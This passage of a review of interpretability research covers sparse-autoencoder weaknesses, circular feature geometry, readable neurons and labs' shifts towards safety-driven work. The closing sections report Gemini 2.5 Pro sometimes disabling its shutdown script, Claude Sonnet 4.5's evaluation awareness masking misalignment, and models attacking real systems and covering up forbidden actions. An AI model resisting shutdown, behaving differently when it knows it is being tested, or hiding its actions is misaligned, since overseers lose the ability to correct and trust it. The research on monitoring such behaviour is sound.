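| Partly re-randomised | Random, at the same scale as the learned ones | Learned |
| Untrained | As they were before training began | As they were before training began |
| Control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token appears |

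For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 randomly chosen features, then used each label to judge which tokens activate the feature (the fuzzing test). In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at every depth, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained model's. The trained version scored clearly higher only in the smallest models, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues saw.

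A random network can score well because it still gives each word its own consistent vector, and traces of that vector survive the random layers. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to find and label. Heap and colleagues checked for such features by measuring the entropy of each feature's activity, or how widely it spreads across tokens. A feature that fires only on "bomb" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy stayed low in the random networks but rose with depth in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts.

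So the SAEs did find something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the usual scores did not reflect it. Heap and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and recommend routinely reporting a random baseline and some measure of abstractness. They also mention a chess experiment in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their explanation is that rare words tend to carry specific meanings, so text is already sparse in a meaningful way before any network processes it, whereas a useful concept in chess may not be rare.

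The random-network control weakens claims based only on label scores. It is much weaker evidence against the steering results for the Golden Gate Bridge and the toxic persona, because a random network has no coherent behaviour to steer.

### Two dictionaries from the same data

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in those starting numbers and matched their features by similarity of direction. For one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the 131,000 features had a counterpart in another run. They found similar mismatches in three models and with several SAE designs. The older ReLU design was more consistent across runs than TopK, even at the same sparsity.

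The other 70% has two possible explanations. The model may represent far more concepts than the dictionary has room for, so each run could pick a different selection of real ones. Dictionaries do leave concepts out. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE, for example, had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Alternatively, each run may divide up the same activations differently, with no division more correct than another. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second view and describe an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

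Either way, this is another reason not to conclude much from a missing feature, since a second dictionary for the same layer might have it.

### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

A feature that seems to track a concept can fail to fire on some examples of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how models represent the first letter of a word, where the right answer is not in dispute. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a feature fired on words that begin with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction also carried the information that the word begins with S, a pattern the researchers call absorption.

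The sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" as (0, 1), so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). These two dictionaries both rebuild it exactly:

| Dictionary | Strengths on "short" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it has the lower penalty, even though the first matches how the model stores the concepts. The encoder can learn to turn off the general feature for "short" by using the vector (1, −1), which gives 1 for an ordinary S-word at (1, 0) and 0 for "short". Training a TopK SAE also favours the second dictionary, because it leaves one of the k active features free to represent something else.

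The same arithmetic that applies to first letters applies whenever one concept implies another. A request about a particular nerve agent is also a request about chemical weapons, so the feature for the agent could fire in place of the general one. The general feature would then fail to fire on exactly the dangers that are common enough in the training data to have their own features.

Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is not enough to eliminate absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues changed the training instead. Their Matryoshka SAE, introduced in 2025, contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation using only its own features. The smallest dictionary has too few features to include one for "short", so its general features must still fire on every case. This reduced absorption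 but made reconstruction slightly less accurate.

Absorption also casts doubt on whether SAE features are the model's own units, and better training may not remove that doubt. A later layer might use "starts with S" to spell a word, the meaning of "short" to choose an antonym, and the exact word "short" to complete a stock phrase. The model would be using all three concepts, and each could have a direction, but the three would not form a dictionary. The direction for the exact word would already include the other two, so adding up all three would count those two twice. An SAE's features have to add up to the activation, and the activation alone isn't enough to determine which set of directions the later layers use.

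### The part that no feature explains

Every SAE leaves out some of the activation. Researchers often measure the effect with "loss recovered", which compares the rise in the model's prediction loss from using the SAE's reconstruction with the rise from replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 with zeros, and is 2.5 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%.

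That score compares the SAE with setting a whole layer's activations to zero, which wrecks a model, so almost anything looks good beside it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed converting the lost half-point into an equivalent reduction in training compute. By this measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually left it performing like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Gao and colleagues had already reported a similar result for their 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, equivalent to about a tenth of the original training compute. Tracing features across several layers requires an SAE at each, which could make the damage worse.

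Replying to Bushnaq, Leo Gao basically agreed, and added that reconstruction is only one measure of quality. Gao suggested also measuring whether people can write an explanation that fits when a feature fires and when it doesn't. Neel Nanda thought the conversion into compute was hard to do accurately, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

A small feature set could miss half of what a model represents and still lose little predictive accuracy, if the missing concepts rarely affect the next word. This is a particular worry for safety, since dangerous behaviour may depend on rare concepts. The error is also partly systematic, so a bigger dictionary would not simply remove it. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of the error vector from the activation with a linear formula, and found that larger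 SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did.

### Days of the week on a circle

Part of the problem may be that some concepts do not fit the form of an SAE feature. A feature has one direction and one strength, which suits a concept that can be more or less present, such as fear, but a day of the week is a position in a cycle.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace of the activations, and the months of the year as points on another. They first found these circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Changing the activation's position on the circle changed the models' answers, so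 the models use the circle to compute them.

On an ideal circle, with Monday at (1, 0), each day is 51.4 degrees further round. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Moving forward two days means rotating by 103 degrees, from whichever day the model starts. The usual tools can go wrong here in several ways:

- **Reading.** Along the Monday direction, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62. One dot product shows how close a day is to Monday but not on which side it lies.
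- **Steering.** Adding the Tuesday direction to a Monday activation gives (1.62, 0.78). This lies halfway between the two days and well outside the circle. To turn Monday into Tuesday, a researcher has to rotate the activation or subtract Monday as well.
- **Averaging.** The seven days average out to the centre of the circle. A difference in means between texts that mention a weekday and texts that don't would therefore miss the circle entirely.

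An SAE could represent the circle with seven features, one for each day. All seven labels would be accurate, but the dictionary would not show that Tuesday comes after Monday, and the model uses that order. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the unexplained geometry of features as an unsolved problem with the method.

Counting can produce a more complicated shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025 on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break and stores this count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. If the curve were a straight line of the same limited extent, 40 and 41 would be almost indistinguishable. Bending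 it into extra dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar while moving others further apart. Some attention heads then rotate this curve relative to a second curve, which represents the total line width, so that the two align when the line is nearly full.

Each dictionary feature for this task responded to a range of character counts, and the ranges overlapped. Together, the features gave a usable but fragmented description of the curve.

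These cases contradict the assumption that each concept has exactly one direction, along which a larger number means more of the concept. They still fit a broader linear picture, because a circle is a pattern in two ordinary directions and a probe with one output per day can tell all seven days apart. Nobody has shown that harm or deception lies on a circle, but Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions, so a single direction was too simple for refusal as well.

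### Were the neurons readable all along?

All these problems come from training a second model to explain the language model. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this step was unnecessary. A neuron is part of the network, so it does not change when someone retrains a sparse autoencoder, and using all of an MLP's neurons leaves no reconstruction error.

The old objection to treating neurons as a model's units was that they respond to unrelated things, which most researchers attributed to superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now disputes the examples that persuaded them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the well-known neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. That neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons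 that people could easily interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in architecture, but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to neurons branching out as they learn. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

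In newer language models each neuron also has two sides, which the essay calls poles. The neuron calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a non-linear function called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

If the gate is 2, SiLU turns it into 1.76. An "up" value of 1.5 then gives an activation of 2.64, and an "up" value of −1.5 gives −2.64. The neuron adds its fixed output vector to the stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so the two signs can have different effects. A rater who mixed examples of both signs would see a neuron with two meanings.

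From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on how jobs are counted. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a rater who includes weak activations will find more jobs. The count also depends on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages are treated as one thing. Cammarata removed the estimate from the essay, then restored it because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

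Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on strong activations. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones it affects, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest, though the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

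AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, because it rarely contains anything similar to the activating passages.
- They removed a neuron and substituted activity predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone.
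- Models used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

### A neuron for John

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) approached the same question by looking mainly at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two questions look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, as the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not include the name.

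They read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing what the model recalled about a fact usually required intervening on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

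The 1% and 90% figures measure different things. A neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated reasons passes Shone and Dunlap's test, but a rater who looks only at the activating texts would say it has two functions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies at least five standards that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. They may require the unit to fire on a coherent set of texts, reliably detect a concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. The "John" neuron would probably fail the coherent-texts standard but could pass the causal-role one. The 1% figure also depends on the J-lens, which can show only concepts that have a single token.

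Independent researchers have not settled how far these results go. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His estimate could be right even if neurons are readable, since someone can know what every word in a long program means and still not know what the program does.

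There is also contrary evidence from AlexNet, an older image model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the directions along which AlexNet's activations vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than its neurons did. This may be weak evidence about current language models if Cammarata is right that newer architectures made neurons easier to interpret.

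### Readable neurons still write in directions

If neurons are readable, there is less reason to describe an MLP's activity with a dictionary of learned features. The case for concept directions hardly changes, because a neuron is itself a direction that switches on in certain contexts, or what Shone and Dunlap call a "context-gated steering vector".

Suppose that one neuron responds to poisons and adds (1, 0.3) to the activation, a second responds to weapons and adds (1, −0.4), and a third responds to stalking and adds (1, 0.1). No single neuron represents harm in general, but every dangerous request moves the activation by about 1 along (1, 0). A researcher who subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on dangerous ones will therefore find a harm direction close to (1, 0), and a later layer can read it with a single dot product. In this example, both the three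 neurons and the single direction correctly describe the activation, but the direction is more convenient for a monitor.

How readable a model's neurons are is poor evidence for or against superposition. An MLP usually has several times more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Concepts could therefore be tidily separated among the neurons and still overlap in the stream, as Linsefors expects. Conversely, unreadable neurons don't prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out.

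Neurons are also only part of the model. A full account of a refusal would need to explain the attention heads, which were central to Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers under harm pressure.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems, using whichever method solved them.

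Their explanation focuses on how they had measured progress. They had hoped that SAEs would make any activation interpretable, and had tried to improve the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. But nobody knew what a lower error meant, or how low it had to be before the features could be trusted. They had learned little about whether their hope was realistic in six months of work after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

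They learned more from proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for a real safety goal. They had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar text, but this was mostly false. Results on removing dangerous knowledge from models were similarly poor. SAEs also worked no better than an ordinary steering vector when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the model's measured misalignment rate from 0% to about 8%.

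Nanda and colleagues say they reduced their SAE research because the usefulness of SAEs didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal or its representation of which people and places it knows facts about. When researchers already know what they want to study, Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples of it and trying simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied when the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

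The announcement drew objections. One commenter argued that important discoveries rarely come from people who ask in advance how their work will be useful, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would make possible. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They argue only that too many researchers already prefer it.

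Anthropic's team described its own change of direction a year later, on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of detail.

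Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new demands than with disappointing results. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" at the time. The team's current work includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.
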